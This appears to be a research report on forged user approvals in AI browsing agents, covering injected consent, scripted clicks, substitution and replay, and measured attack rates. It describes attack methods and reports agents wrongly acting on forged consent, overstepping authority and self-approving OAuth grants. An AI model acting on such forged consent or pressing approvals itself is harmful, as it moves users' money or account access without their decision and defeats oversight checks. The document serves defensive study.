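# Forged user approvals in AI browsing agents

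## What an approval is in a browsing agent, and where it can be faked

A browsing agent is software in which a language model operates a web browser for a user. The user writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, clicks, types and submits forms until the model determines that the task is finished. People use these agents to shop, book travel, answer mail and pay bills. Some of these actions cost money and some can't be undone, so developers usually make the software stop and ask the user before continuing. An *approval* is the user's decision that a particular action may go ahead. A *forged approval* is a signal that the software accepts as the user's approval even though the user made no such decision.

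Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a 120-euro invoice from a local printing firm named in the request. An attacker wants 1,200 euros sent to another account. The agent can operate the user's online bank, so it could make either payment, but the user would refuse the second one if they saw it. The attacker therefore has to keep the agent from asking the user, or get it to accept an approval that didn't come from the user.

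### The loop, the session and the gate

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, describes the agent as a loop. A framework converts the current page into a form the model can process, and the model outputs its next action, such as clicking, typing or visiting another address. The framework performs that action in the browser, then repeats the process with the resulting page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that the conversion loses a lot of information. The model receives a screenshot or text, and in the text a stranger's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just words. A browser would prevent the advertisement from pressing the button, but the model receives the two together and has no reliable way to tell who wrote which words.

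*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It needs no code, so it gets past the filters websites use to remove hostile scripts. *Injected consent*, the kind most relevant to approvals, is text in a page, email or document that claims or implies that the user has approved something.

What a misled agent can do depends on its *session*, the browser state, such as cookies, that a website uses to recognize a signed-in user. The bank cannot tell from the cookie whether a person or an agent submitted the form. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by the sessions they start with. An agent built as a browser extension works in the user's everyday browser and has access to every site where the user is signed in. An agent that launches a clean browser on the user's machine or runs on a remote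 server starts with no sign-ins, though some remote services keep them from one task to the next. In the printer's invoice example, this difference disappears once the user signs in to the bank in the agent's browser.

Two older web protections weaken when an agent operates the browser. Browsers separate sites by *origin*, the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one site cannot read the contents of another site's pages. An agent, however, can carry data between origins itself, as when it copies the account number from an invoice on one origin into the bank's form on another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that existing agentic browsers frequently violate the policy, even with no attacker present. Some of these violations are unavoidable, because paying an invoice requires carrying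 an account number from one site to another. The other protection is the assumption that a human is behind each action. Browsers allow pop-ups, for instance, only after the user has interacted with the page. Iqbal notes that such a check no longer establishes much about the user when an agent does the clicking.

Other extensions are a further complication, because a browsing agent that is itself an extension shares the browser with whatever else the user has installed. According to Google's documentation, an extension's content scripts, which run inside web pages, can read and change those pages and pass information back to the extension.

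The *gate* is the component that holds an action back until it has an approval. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that Google's browser requires confirmation before its agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause". That wording matters to an auditor because the pause may depend on a model recognising the action as consequential, whereas a fixed list triggers the bank confirmation.

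Chrome also has a separate model that accepts or rejects each proposed step. It uses only data about the action, not unfiltered web content. This is an *automated approver*, a model or rule that decides in the user's place whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's guidance for its Chrome agent describes a default mode in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs the user's attention, and a manual mode for people who want to review everything. An attacker may only need to make the screening model treat an action as already approved by the user, without imitating a click.

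### Authority from one place, the target from another

The underlying problem is older than the web. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing data using its own permission, so the user didn't need any.

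Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the user's directory, since people have good reasons to send output elsewhere, and a list of forbidden names would need revising whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy argues that the problem arises because the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot state whose authority it is using for each write. A *confused deputy* is a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another party. Hardy's remedy was to combine naming a file and the right to write to it in a single object, a capability, so that a caller could not have a file written by supplying only its name.

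Hossen applies the analysis to browsing, where the session supplies the authority and the page supplies the target. Nothing checks, when the agent acts, whether the authority was meant for that target. Websites have defences against requests forged by other sites, but these typically tie a request to the site's genuine form, so they don't stop an agent that fills in that form.

The fix cannot be for the agent to ignore what pages say, because even the legitimate payment to the printer depends on information from a page. The user named the firm and the amount but almost certainly not the account number, which comes from the invoice. Somebody has to check that number, and the approval is the user's chance to do it.

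### Forgery and its two neighbours

If 1,200 euros has left a user's account through a browsing agent, at least three different things may have gone wrong with the approval, and the bank statement looks the same in each case.

An approval is forged when the user has made no decision and the gate mistakes some other signal for an approval, such as a sentence in the invoice, a click that a script produced, or a record that someone had edited.

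A user may also make a real decision based on a false description. The dialog might read "Pay the printer 120 euros?" while the form behind it holds a larger sum and a different account. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) traces this problem in coding agents to the agent writing the text of its own approval dialog, which lets an agent under an attacker's control describe one action and run another. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to browsers, listing harmless padding, dangerous details pushed out of view and misleading summaries as ways to get a real click for the wrong action.

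In the remaining case, the description was accurate and the user really approved the action, but the software then applied the approval to a different one. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) gives an example similar to the printer's. An administrator reviews and approves a transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. A user who can request transfers but not authorise them then replaces the pending details with 2,000 units to another destination, and the product executes the replacement under the administrator's approval. Changing the action after approval and before execution is *substitution*. Using an approval a second time, or in another session, is *replay*.

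Kumar's term covers both the false description and the later substitution, since each breaks the link between a human decision and the operation carried out on its authority. It explicitly excludes confirmations forged without any human decision. For builders, it helps to group the cases by the fix each one needs. To stop forgery, the gate has to verify where the "yes" came from. To prevent a false description, it has to generate the question from the action the agent will actually take. To prevent substitution, the approval has to specify the action it authorizes.

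This report focuses on forgery. It also covers substitution and replay, because an attacker who cannot forge an approval can wait for a genuine one and use it elsewhere. *Binding* is meant to prevent this by making an approval valid only for one fully specified action. The report discusses false descriptions only where a defence depends on the user having read a true one. A user knowingly approving a harmful payment that is accurately displayed is a separate problem, which both Kumar and Kodathala's group set aside.

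An auditor can usually tell the three cases apart afterwards if the log holds the user's input event, the text on the screen at that moment and the action that ran. If there is no genuine input event, the approval was forged. If there is one but the text does not match the action pending at that moment, the description was false. If the text matches the pending action but a different action ran, someone changed the action after the user approved it. Many logs record only that an approval existed, so the three cases look the same.

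### One payment, from the user to the bank

The *approval path* is everything an approval passes through between the user and the component that carries out the action. Some forgeries take effect before the gate prompts the user, so this description starts with the request.

1. The user types the request into the agent's panel, and the software treats those words as the user's. Anything else that can write into that channel speaks with the user's voice. The Hacker News (March 2026) reported a flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension that had allowed any website to insert prompts as if the user had written them.

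2. The agent opens the invoice and reads the amount and the account number. Injected consent can enter here, for example as a note implying that the user has already cleared a change of account. It does harm only if some later component lets the model's belief about consent count as consent.

3. The agent fills in the bank's form and proposes to submit it, and the software decides whether this needs an approval. If that decision rests on the agent's own statement that the user asked for the action, a misled agent can talk its way past the question. In the tests by Kodathala's group such a statement was enough, on its own, to skip approval for a change to the agent's memory.

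4. The gate stores the pending payment in the *run state*, the stored record from which a paused agent resumes, including pending actions and approvals, and puts the question on the screen. A web page can draw a convincing copy of that question inside its own area. The genuine one should appear on a *trusted interface*, a part of the screen or device that neither web pages nor the agent can draw on or answer.

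5. The user presses the button, and the press reaches the gate as an event or a message. A script can send something very similar. The Hacker News (July 2026) described how the same Anthropic extension accepted a script's click as the user's, because it never consulted the flag with which the browser marks the difference. That click started a task and did not approve one: in the default mode an approval box still stood between the forged click and the user's mail. For users who had switched on the mode that acts without asking, nothing did.

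6. The gate records "approved" in the run state and the agent resumes. Whoever can write to that store may be able to write that word, or change the payment next to it.

7. The software submits the form, and the bank receives a request in the user's session. Some services show a confirmation page of their own at this point. If the agent can press the button there, the page adds little, and Hossen's experiments show agents doing exactly that on behalf of a third party. A code that only the user can obtain is another matter. European payment rules require such a code to be specific to the amount and the payee, and require the payer to see both.

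The seventh step is easy to overlook because the agent's developer may see the bank's confirmation as the bank's responsibility, while the bank assumes a person is reading it.

### Who can write where

How likely each of these entries is depends on what access the attacker has. The easiest access to get is the ability to put text on a page the agent will read. In Shapira and colleagues' threat model, this takes only a comment, a review or an advertisement, and the page can belong to an honest site. Iqbal cites measurements that find third parties on 92% of web pages. Hossen's attacker can also link to pages on the target service and register an application there, but cannot tamper with the user's task, the agent's instructions, the model or the browser.

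An attacker who controls another extension is in a stronger position, and that position isn't very hard to get. LayerX, a browser-security company, reported in May 2026 that an extension with no declared permissions could send instructions to Anthropic's extension, which accepted them from anything running on the claude.ai site without checking which script sent them. Compromising a page process takes more skill, because the attacker needs a flaw in the browser itself. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* describes what such a process might attempt, including forging internal browser messages and impersonating an extension's content script. It also describes what the browser should still prevent, such as spoofed permission dialogs. Its section on forged user gestures is labelled "work in progress", and the project lists one kind, gestures that give a web origin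 extra capabilities, as unprotected. An approval gate that relies on the page process to report user gestures has the same gap.

People who can write to stored state are often insiders with limited access. Kumar's attackers include the person who started a task and a remote agent with a narrow right to update it, and they don't need to control the model. Kumar excludes anyone who can rewrite every trusted approval field in the database, reasoning that such a person already controls the authorisation system.

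| Position | Can write to | Should not be able to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Page author | Text and images the agent reads; links; anything drawn inside the page's own area | The user's request, the agent's instructions, the browser's dialogs |
| Other extension | Pages it has access to; scripted clicks in them; messages to any extension that accepts them | Another extension's side panel |
| Compromised page process | Its own pages; internal messages to the rest of the browser, some under a false identity | Browser dialogs, the address bar, other sites' cookies |
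| Writer of stored state | Pending actions, conversation history or approval records, depending on access | A dialog on a trusted interface; keys kept outside the store |
| Misled agent | Clicks and form entries in the session; the chat; its own description of the action; whatever its tools and host expose | Any trusted interface |

An attacker can combine these positions. If the agent follows text written by a page author, that author gains most of what the last row lists. An approval gate that blocks forgeries from pages but not from the agent itself therefore protects less than it seems to.

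### Can anything the agent or a page controls produce this "yes"?

That basic audit question applies to every signal the gate accepts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) derives it from multi-factor authentication. A second factor adds protection because an attacker who compromises the first cannot reach it. If a victim types a password and a one-time code into the same phishing page, the two amount to one factor against that phisher. Likewise, an approval protects an action only if taking over the agent does not also give the attacker the approval, and only if the approval is bound to the exact action that runs.

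To make the test precise, they define the agent's reach as its memory and context, every tool it can call, every output it reads, every surface it can read or write (including the chat with the user), the machine it runs on, and any credentials on that machine. An attacker who controls all of this and nothing else may find up to six weaknesses in an approval. The last column of the table applies them to the simplest approval, a "yes" typed in the agent's chat.

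| Weakness | The attacker can | Example | A "yes" in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Observe or reconstruct an accepted response | The user pastes a one-time code into the chat | Weak: the word stands in the agent's context |
| Forgeable | Compute an accepted response without the user | The gate accepts an "approved" field that any program can fill in | Weak: the word contains no secret |
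| Answerable | Use the channel on which the response arrives | The confirm button sits on a page the agent can click | Weak: the agent can write to the chat |
| Overlayable | Influence the question other than through the action itself, outside a region marked untrusted | The agent writes "Pay the printer 120 euros?" above the button | Weak: the agent words the question |
| Substitutable | Run a different action on the response | Approval for 120 euros releases 1,200 | Weak, unless the software ties the answer to a stored action |
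| Replayable | Get two executions, or one in another session, from a single response | Last month's "yes" pays the invoice again | Depends on whether the software spends each answer once |

The bottom two rows depend more on the software that receives the word than on the word itself. In Kodathala and colleagues' formal model, an in-chat "yes" fails on independence and binding, since an action the human never approved can run, but it passes on single use because the gateway retires each approval after one execution. A product that only searches the conversation for an affirmative answer would lack this protection.

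Approvals can also fail because an agent or product accepts them from the wrong source. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email but then sought verification from the possibly compromised account itself. LayerX got past the confirmations in Anthropic's extension by having another extension supply the affirmative replies, and concluded that the product did not tie approvals to particular actions. Anthropic then added approvals in a side panel that other extensions cannot operate directly. This closed the route LayerX had used to supply replies, but LayerX still found a way to start the agent in a mode that does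 not ask for approval.

Under a strict reading of the test, an approval with any one of the six weaknesses does not count as an independent factor. Even a passkey (a signing key that the user releases with a fingerprint, face or PIN) gives no independence if it sits on the agent's own machine, because the agent's reach includes its host. For a product that runs in somebody's everyday browser, applying the test separately to each attacker position is more informative. A confirmation that the browser draws outside the page can be sound against a page author and against a misled agent confined to web content, but worthless against malware on the laptop. An in-chat "yes" does not protect against a misled agent, and any page the agent reads may be enough to mislead it.

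## Keeping page text from counting as the user's consent

To forge a user's consent, an attacker only has to write that the user has approved, somewhere the agent will read it. In the printer's case, the claim might be in the email that came with the invoice, and an agent that took it as the user's approval might pay the new account without asking.

### Four forms of the claim

In the simplest form, the sender claims earlier approval, writing that the user cleared the change of account last week or that company policy already lets assistants make such payments. An attacker can also write text that poses as a message from the user, such as a forged reply at the bottom of an email thread. Sometimes a third party, such as a colleague or another software agent, reports the approval. Other attackers may argue only that the user would have agreed, because the matter is routine and a delay would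 hurt the user.

Kodathala and colleagues describe an impersonation from *Agents of Chaos*, the red-team study. Someone who did not own the agent changed their display name on the chat service Discord to the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent inferred from the name and tone that this was its owner, then deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

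| Form | Signal the agent trusts | Missing check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier approval | A sender's statement about the past | Whether the gate holds a record of that approval | Consult the gate's own record, and ask the user if it is empty |
| Text posing as the user | A name, layout or style that resembles the user's | Which channel delivered the text | Accept approvals only from the user's input channel |
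| Reported approval | The word of a colleague or another agent | Whether the user made the decision | Ask the user, and show the report as background |
| Presumed approval | An argument about what the user would want | Whether any decision exists | Treat the lack of a decision as a refusal |

Any of these is harder to spot once the agent has saved it to memory, where it can be mistaken for one of the user's standing preferences.

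### Why a model can mistake page text for the user's words

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the web page and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence of text. The software labels the source of each part with a role tag, such as "user" or "tool". Developers train the model to obey text tagged as the user's and to treat text tagged as a tool's, including web pages, as information.

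In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role tags determine how a model internally represents the source of text. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tag. They then ran it on real messages that people had written to assistants, but placed those messages under the tool tag, roughly as happens when a web page contains text that reads like a user's request. Across four models, the classifier still rated the text 76% to 88% "user" on average and never more than 20% "tool", so the way the text sounded affected the rating much more than its tag did.

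Injected text can also pass as the user's simply by claiming to come from the user. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed command, which told an agent to send out a private file, and ranked them by how strongly the model registered the command as the user's. Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%. In 1,000 attacks, the agent complied 2% of the time where this measure was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

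That is a correlation, and the models they probed are mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters). A companion experiment makes a causal link more plausible. Ye and colleagues forged text in the style of a model's own reasoning, and the attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When they rewrote the same arguments in a different style, success fell to 10%. This suggests that an attacker could target an approval path by writing what looks like the agent's own conclusion that the user has consented, instead of impersonating the user.

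Role confusion can't fully explain why forged approvals work, because a model may correctly classify a text as an email and still treat the sender's claims about the user as true.

### Forged consent in an inbox

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for tool-using agents, included attack text that posed as a message from the user, but that text came with an explicit instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested subtler claims. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one version, the sender asserts that the user's assistant already has authority to reply. In the other, the clause is neutral, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. In half of the test conditions, the user had asked only for something like a summary, so any reply was unauthorized.

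Under that restriction, the open model Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false authority claim and 49.8% of those without it. The claim therefore added only about four points to a failure that mostly occurred without it, since the model tended to reply whenever somebody seemed to want a reply. An auditor who tested injected consent without a neutral control would badly misread the 54% as the effect of the claim.

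Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better against the same kind of email, sending an unauthorized reply in 0.67% of 150 sampled scenarios. In one trace, it told the user that the sender was claiming a permission the user had never given. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had an attacking model rewrite the emails using feedback on the assistant's responses, in three independent attempts of up to 15 rounds each. The attack success rate rose to 96.7%, and the attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

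The most common change replaced a sender's claim of permission with a forged earlier message from the user. Sonnet 4.6 then described the permission as something the user had stated, rather than something the sender had asserted. In the published trace, it still declined to act on one forged message because the permission was too vague to cover a formal audit record. So the model was comparing the scope of the consent with the action, as a careful assistant should, but it had no way to check whether the user had written the message. Emails that worked on Sonnet 4.6 also worked, without changes, on GPT-5.4 (63.3%), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

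These percentages need careful interpretation because the assistant's instructions told it to send directly when sending seemed appropriate and not to ask the user first, so no confirmation step could stop the action once a model accepted a forged approval. The actions were routine replies, for which a model is presumably less likely to question an approval than for a bank transfer. All four models now have successors. The 96.7% measures how often forged text could get a good model of early 2026 to treat consent as given when the attacker could keep trying.

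The paper also reports a 79.0% success rate for a second set of attacks, in which the researchers forbade the attacking model to fabricate authorization, quotations or policies. The model had to argue that sending was the right thing to do, which is close to the fourth form above. The figure is for GPT-5.2 because these attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the result as qualitative because the attacker often broke the rule and invented consent anyway. The first set is the relevant one for forged approvals, and the second gives at most a hint that an argument can get an agent to send without a claim that the user approved.

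### Does an agent have to fall for this?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts, such as who asked for it and whether the user agreed.
2. For any such fact, an attacker can supply a false statement that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
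3. The agent can verify some statements but not others. There can therefore be an honest situation and a hostile one in which it has exactly the same information.
4. With the same information, the agent acts with the same probability.

If that probability is *p*, the agent wrongly acts with probability *p* in the hostile situation and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p* in the honest one. These error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. For example, an agent that pays 30% of the time on an email it cannot check will pay 30% of the fraudulent invoices of this kind and refuse 70% of the genuine ones.

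The arithmetic is correct and the first two premises are hard to dispute, so whether the conclusion holds depends on the third. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. They add that a trusted verifier can remove the ambiguity.

A gate can be that kind of verifier because whether the user has approved a payment is unusually easy to find out, since the user is present and can answer. If the gate counts only the approvals in its own record, an email about an approval the user supposedly gave elsewhere leaves that record empty, whether the email is honest or hostile. In both cases, the gate prompts the user to confirm. A user who really did agree by email has to confirm again, which is inconvenient, but much less so than a refused payment. The theorem has no term for asking the user, unless asking is counted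 as extra verification.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and that people pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. The gate also establishes only that the user consented. It doesn't establish that the new account number belongs to the printer, and the user may be no better able than the agent to tell. So the argument has force against a fully autonomous agent that must decide from what it reads. But when the question is whether the user consented, a builder can design the system so that the agent never has to rely on page text for the answer.

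### One way in for an approval

Only the user's own channel can approve an action. The code that handles the user's input is the only code that can write an approval into the gate's record. The model can propose an action, but nothing it outputs can mark the action as approved. Pages, emails and other agents can influence the proposal but can't approve it. If a thread contains a message in which the user seems to agree, the agent can show that message when it asks the user for approval. This helps a user who really wrote the message and is otherwise harmless, since the message doesn't count as approval.

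The same rule has to apply to the earlier decision about whether an action needs approval. That decision should depend on the type of action, the amount and the recipient, not on the model's report that the user has already agreed.

Putting the rule in the model's instructions is much weaker than enforcing it in code. When Hossen told the model that only the user's task authorizes a grant, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. Even enforcement in code depends on a user input channel that websites can't write to, which Anthropic's Chrome extension lacked while any website could insert prompts into it.

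Model developers publish similar rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three parties that can instruct the model: Anthropic, the operator who builds a product on it, and the user. It classes emails, search results and tool outputs as "conversational inputs", and says Claude should treat any instructions in them "as information rather than as commands". This covers an email that orders a payment, but it helps less with injected consent, which need not contain a command. A false statement that the user has agreed is already information, so a model could follow the rule exactly and still give the statement some weight.

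The constitution is stricter about text in the user's turn that purports to come from the operator or Anthropic. If nothing verifies that text, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust, though it can be less wary of instructions to be more cautious. Applying the same rule to approvals would let an unverified message cancel a payment but never release one, which seems a sensible default for a gate too.

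When a main agent starts helper agents (*subagents*), what they send back counts as a conversational input, so a subagent's report that the user approved something has no authority of its own. But the main agent acts as operator or user to its subagents, so if an email has misled it about consent, the subagent receives the error with a user's authority.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by source. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a "Chain of Command" in which every instruction has an authority level that the model uses to resolve conflicts. In an earlier version, the order from highest to lowest was platform, developers, users, guidelines and untrusted text, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This approach has the same problem as Anthropic's rule. Ranking decides which of two conflicting instructions wins, but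 a claim of consent is presented as an addition to the user's instructions and doesn't conflict with them.

### Training and detectors

Extra training against prompt injection did not solve the problem when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran their paired emails on Meta's SecAlign-70B, a version of the same Llama model with that training. When the user had asked only for read-only work, SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority and 85.1% of the neutral ones, both well above the rates for plain Llama. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 conventional, human-written injections, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them to the user as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for plain Llama.

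Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suspect that the training either taught the model to resist familiar attack phrasing or assumed a simpler setting in which outside content never justifies an action. Ye and colleagues draw a related distinction between recognising a familiar attack and identifying where text came from. Only the second carries over to new attacks. The result covers one open model and one training method, so it doesn't show that training can't work, and Sonnet 4.6's near-zero rate on the unrevised emails suggests that a model can learn not to act on a stranger's claim about its user. The forged quotation is harder because it appears to be the user's own words.

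Detectors screen the text separately from the agent. Given only the emails, two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the authority claims from the neutral clauses, where guessing would score 0.5. Their poor performance is unsurprising, because a detector that doesn't know what the user asked for has little evidence to use.

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that reads the user's instruction together with the page's HTML and a screenshot. It runs alongside the agent so that it adds no delay. They trained it on about 177,000 samples, roughly half of them harmless. Many of the harmless samples also contain inserted text, in the same kinds of pop-ups, comments and messages as the attacks, which should discourage the detector from flagging everything that looks added. They then trained it further on text aimed at the detector itself, and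 after that against an attacking model that learned from its failures.

Cao and colleagues report nearly perfect recall (the share of attacks caught) on benchmarks unlike the training data, and a low rate of false alarms. Other detectors did much worse on their test set. Prompt Guard 2 caught 9.4% of the attacks and BrowseSafe, a detector made for browsing agents, caught 19.4%, both without false alarms. General-purpose models caught far more but also flagged some harmless pages. GPT-5.4 caught 92% of the attacks and, judging from its scores, flagged about 5% of the harmless pages. At that rate, a task that opens 20 harmless pages would raise one false alarm on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97% of the attacks and flagged about one harmless page in six.

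It is unclear how far any of this transfers to injected consent. The attacks in WARD's training data have goals that a detector can look for, such as leaking the user's data or performing an unauthorized action. But a supplier's note that "we agreed this on the phone" can read the same whether it is true or false, which makes it another example of the theorem's indistinguishable pair. A detector can reduce how much hostile text reaches the agent and attach warnings to what gets through, but passing the detector does not turn a page's text into the user's approval.

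### What an automated approver should read

An automated approver is usually also a model, so whatever persuades the agent might persuade the approver. Builders can partly control this risk because they choose what the approver reads.

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much that choice matters. They asked 15 models from nine vendors to judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly unusual, under three conditions. In the first, the model saw the agent's own description of the action. In the second, it saw a card that trusted software had built from the actual call, with the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. In the third, it saw the same card without the box. Each model judged every item four times per condition, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

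The models refused 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card, and all 15 models improved. In one example, the user wanted a report sent to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to another address without mentioning it in the description. In the single pass at the most deterministic setting, every model approved this email from the description and refused it from the card. For attacks that added a recipient, forged the description or hid a harmful detail with padding, the refusal rate rose from zero to 100%, as expected, because the description showed no sign of the attack. The models caught 96% of lookalike web addresses even from the description, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address there. The lowest refusal rate with the card was 88%, for attacks that swapped in a visible but plausible value.

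The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test. Kodathala and colleagues had filled message bodies with placeholder strings to avoid using real content. The card displayed these strings, and the models cited them in 88 of the 103 refusals. One model objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the catch rate, which would still be 92% if every attack refusal that cited one were counted as a miss. Builders should probably expect some unnecessary refusals in practice, though fewer than in the test, because a card that shows more gives an approver more to object to.

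Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of these models. For a simulated approver that treats whatever the agent writes as true, removing it cut the attack success rate from 54% to 5%. Leaving the explanation out looks safer, at least when the approver is a model and nobody needs the explanation for convenience.

The attacks the team singles out mostly misdescribe or conceal the action. With injected consent, the agent could instead openly name the strange recipient and add that the user agreed to it. Anthropic designed the approver in Claude Code, its coding agent, with this in mind. In *auto mode*, a classifier decides on actions in the user's place, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own prose because the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved the action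 earlier. It also removes tool results because hostile text enters through them. A claim of consent in a web page therefore cannot directly reach the approver. The separate model that checks each step in Chrome follows a similar principle.

When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in the input.

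Because of this restriction, the approver can't see the printer's invoice, so it can't check whether the agent copied the account number faithfully, took it from an attacker's note or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges this gap for identifiers in coding tasks and accepts it. Builders should not accept it for payments, where the account is what the attacker wants to change. The software could give the approver a label naming the site a value came from, without any of the site's text, but the label wouldn't establish who owns the account.

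The restriction also doesn't stop an approver from reading too much into real consent. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as permission. One user, for example, had asked for a pull request to be cleaned up, which doesn't amount to permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic tried to correct this through the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

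Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found the same tendency in agents when no attacker was present. They wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague made one request the user had authorized and one the user had not, which was to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorized request in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, the rate dropped to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A stated limit is still only an instruction, however, and a model may not follow it.

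Subagents can again let reported approvals pass as the user's consent. The classifier watching a subagent sees the main agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so every delegated task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task, while it can still see that the agent, not the user, chose the task. The classifier runs again when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it, but this second check only attaches a warning.

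Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the product returns to manual approval if the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. Users can also write rules that forbid certain actions or make the agent always ask first, which Anthropic's configuration reference says apply before the classifier runs. A browsing agent needs similar rules for payments to new recipients, so that it asks the user even if a model has concluded that they already consented.

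## When the agent itself presses the approve button

Even if the agent's own gate ignores every claim of consent in a page, a website can still record an approval the user never gave, because websites have their own approval steps. When a photo-printing app requests access to someone's online albums, the album service shows a consent screen with the app's name, the access requested and a button. If someone presses that button in a signed-in session, the service treats the press as the account holder's decision. This used to be a fair inference, since the person who had signed in was nearly always the one using the mouse. But when an agent holds the session, the service can't distinguish the agent's press from the user's, so it records an approval even if the user never saw the screen.

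### Access that outlasts the task

Approvals of OAuth grants and webhooks matter especially here because their effects continue after the agent has finished. *OAuth* is a standard that lets an account holder give another application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Each grant has a *client* (the application asking), an account and a *scope* (what the client may do there). A *webhook* is a web address to which a service sends a message whenever something happens in an account, such as a customer paying a bill, so whoever controls the address receives the messages.

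Either one takes a single form submission. A fraudulent payment appears on the next bank statement, but a grant or webhook may be visible only on a settings page that the user rarely opens.

### Why the older defences miss it

Websites already defend against attacks that misuse a signed-in session. In *cross-site request forgery*, a hostile page makes the user's browser send another site a request that the attacker wrote, with the user's cookies attached. The usual defences don't stop an agent, because it fills in the site's genuine form.

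In *clickjacking*, the attacker puts the genuine page in a disguised frame, so that the user clicks on something that looks harmless and hits the real button underneath. Sites can forbid other sites from framing them, but this defense doesn't apply to an agent that opens the consent page without a frame.

*Consent phishing* is even closer. The attacker registers an application with the service and persuades a signed-in person to approve it on the genuine consent screen. The person is deceived but still makes a decision. Hossen points out that when an agent holds the session, the attacker only has to get the agent to approve the application, and no human sees the screen. The same trick then produces a forged approval.

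### 73 approvals in 73 runs

To measure how often this happens, Hossen built a test server that gave each party its own host name, so the browser treated them as separate origins. In the first scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. Someone has added a two-sentence note to the page that presents an access approval as a step required before the export can proceed. The note links to a consent page on another origin, where an outside application requests access to the user's account.

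In the second scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the added note contains a webhook address on an outside host. The user has delegated some setup work but hasn't chosen where the account's billing events should go. Neither note includes an instruction for the agent to disregard its task.

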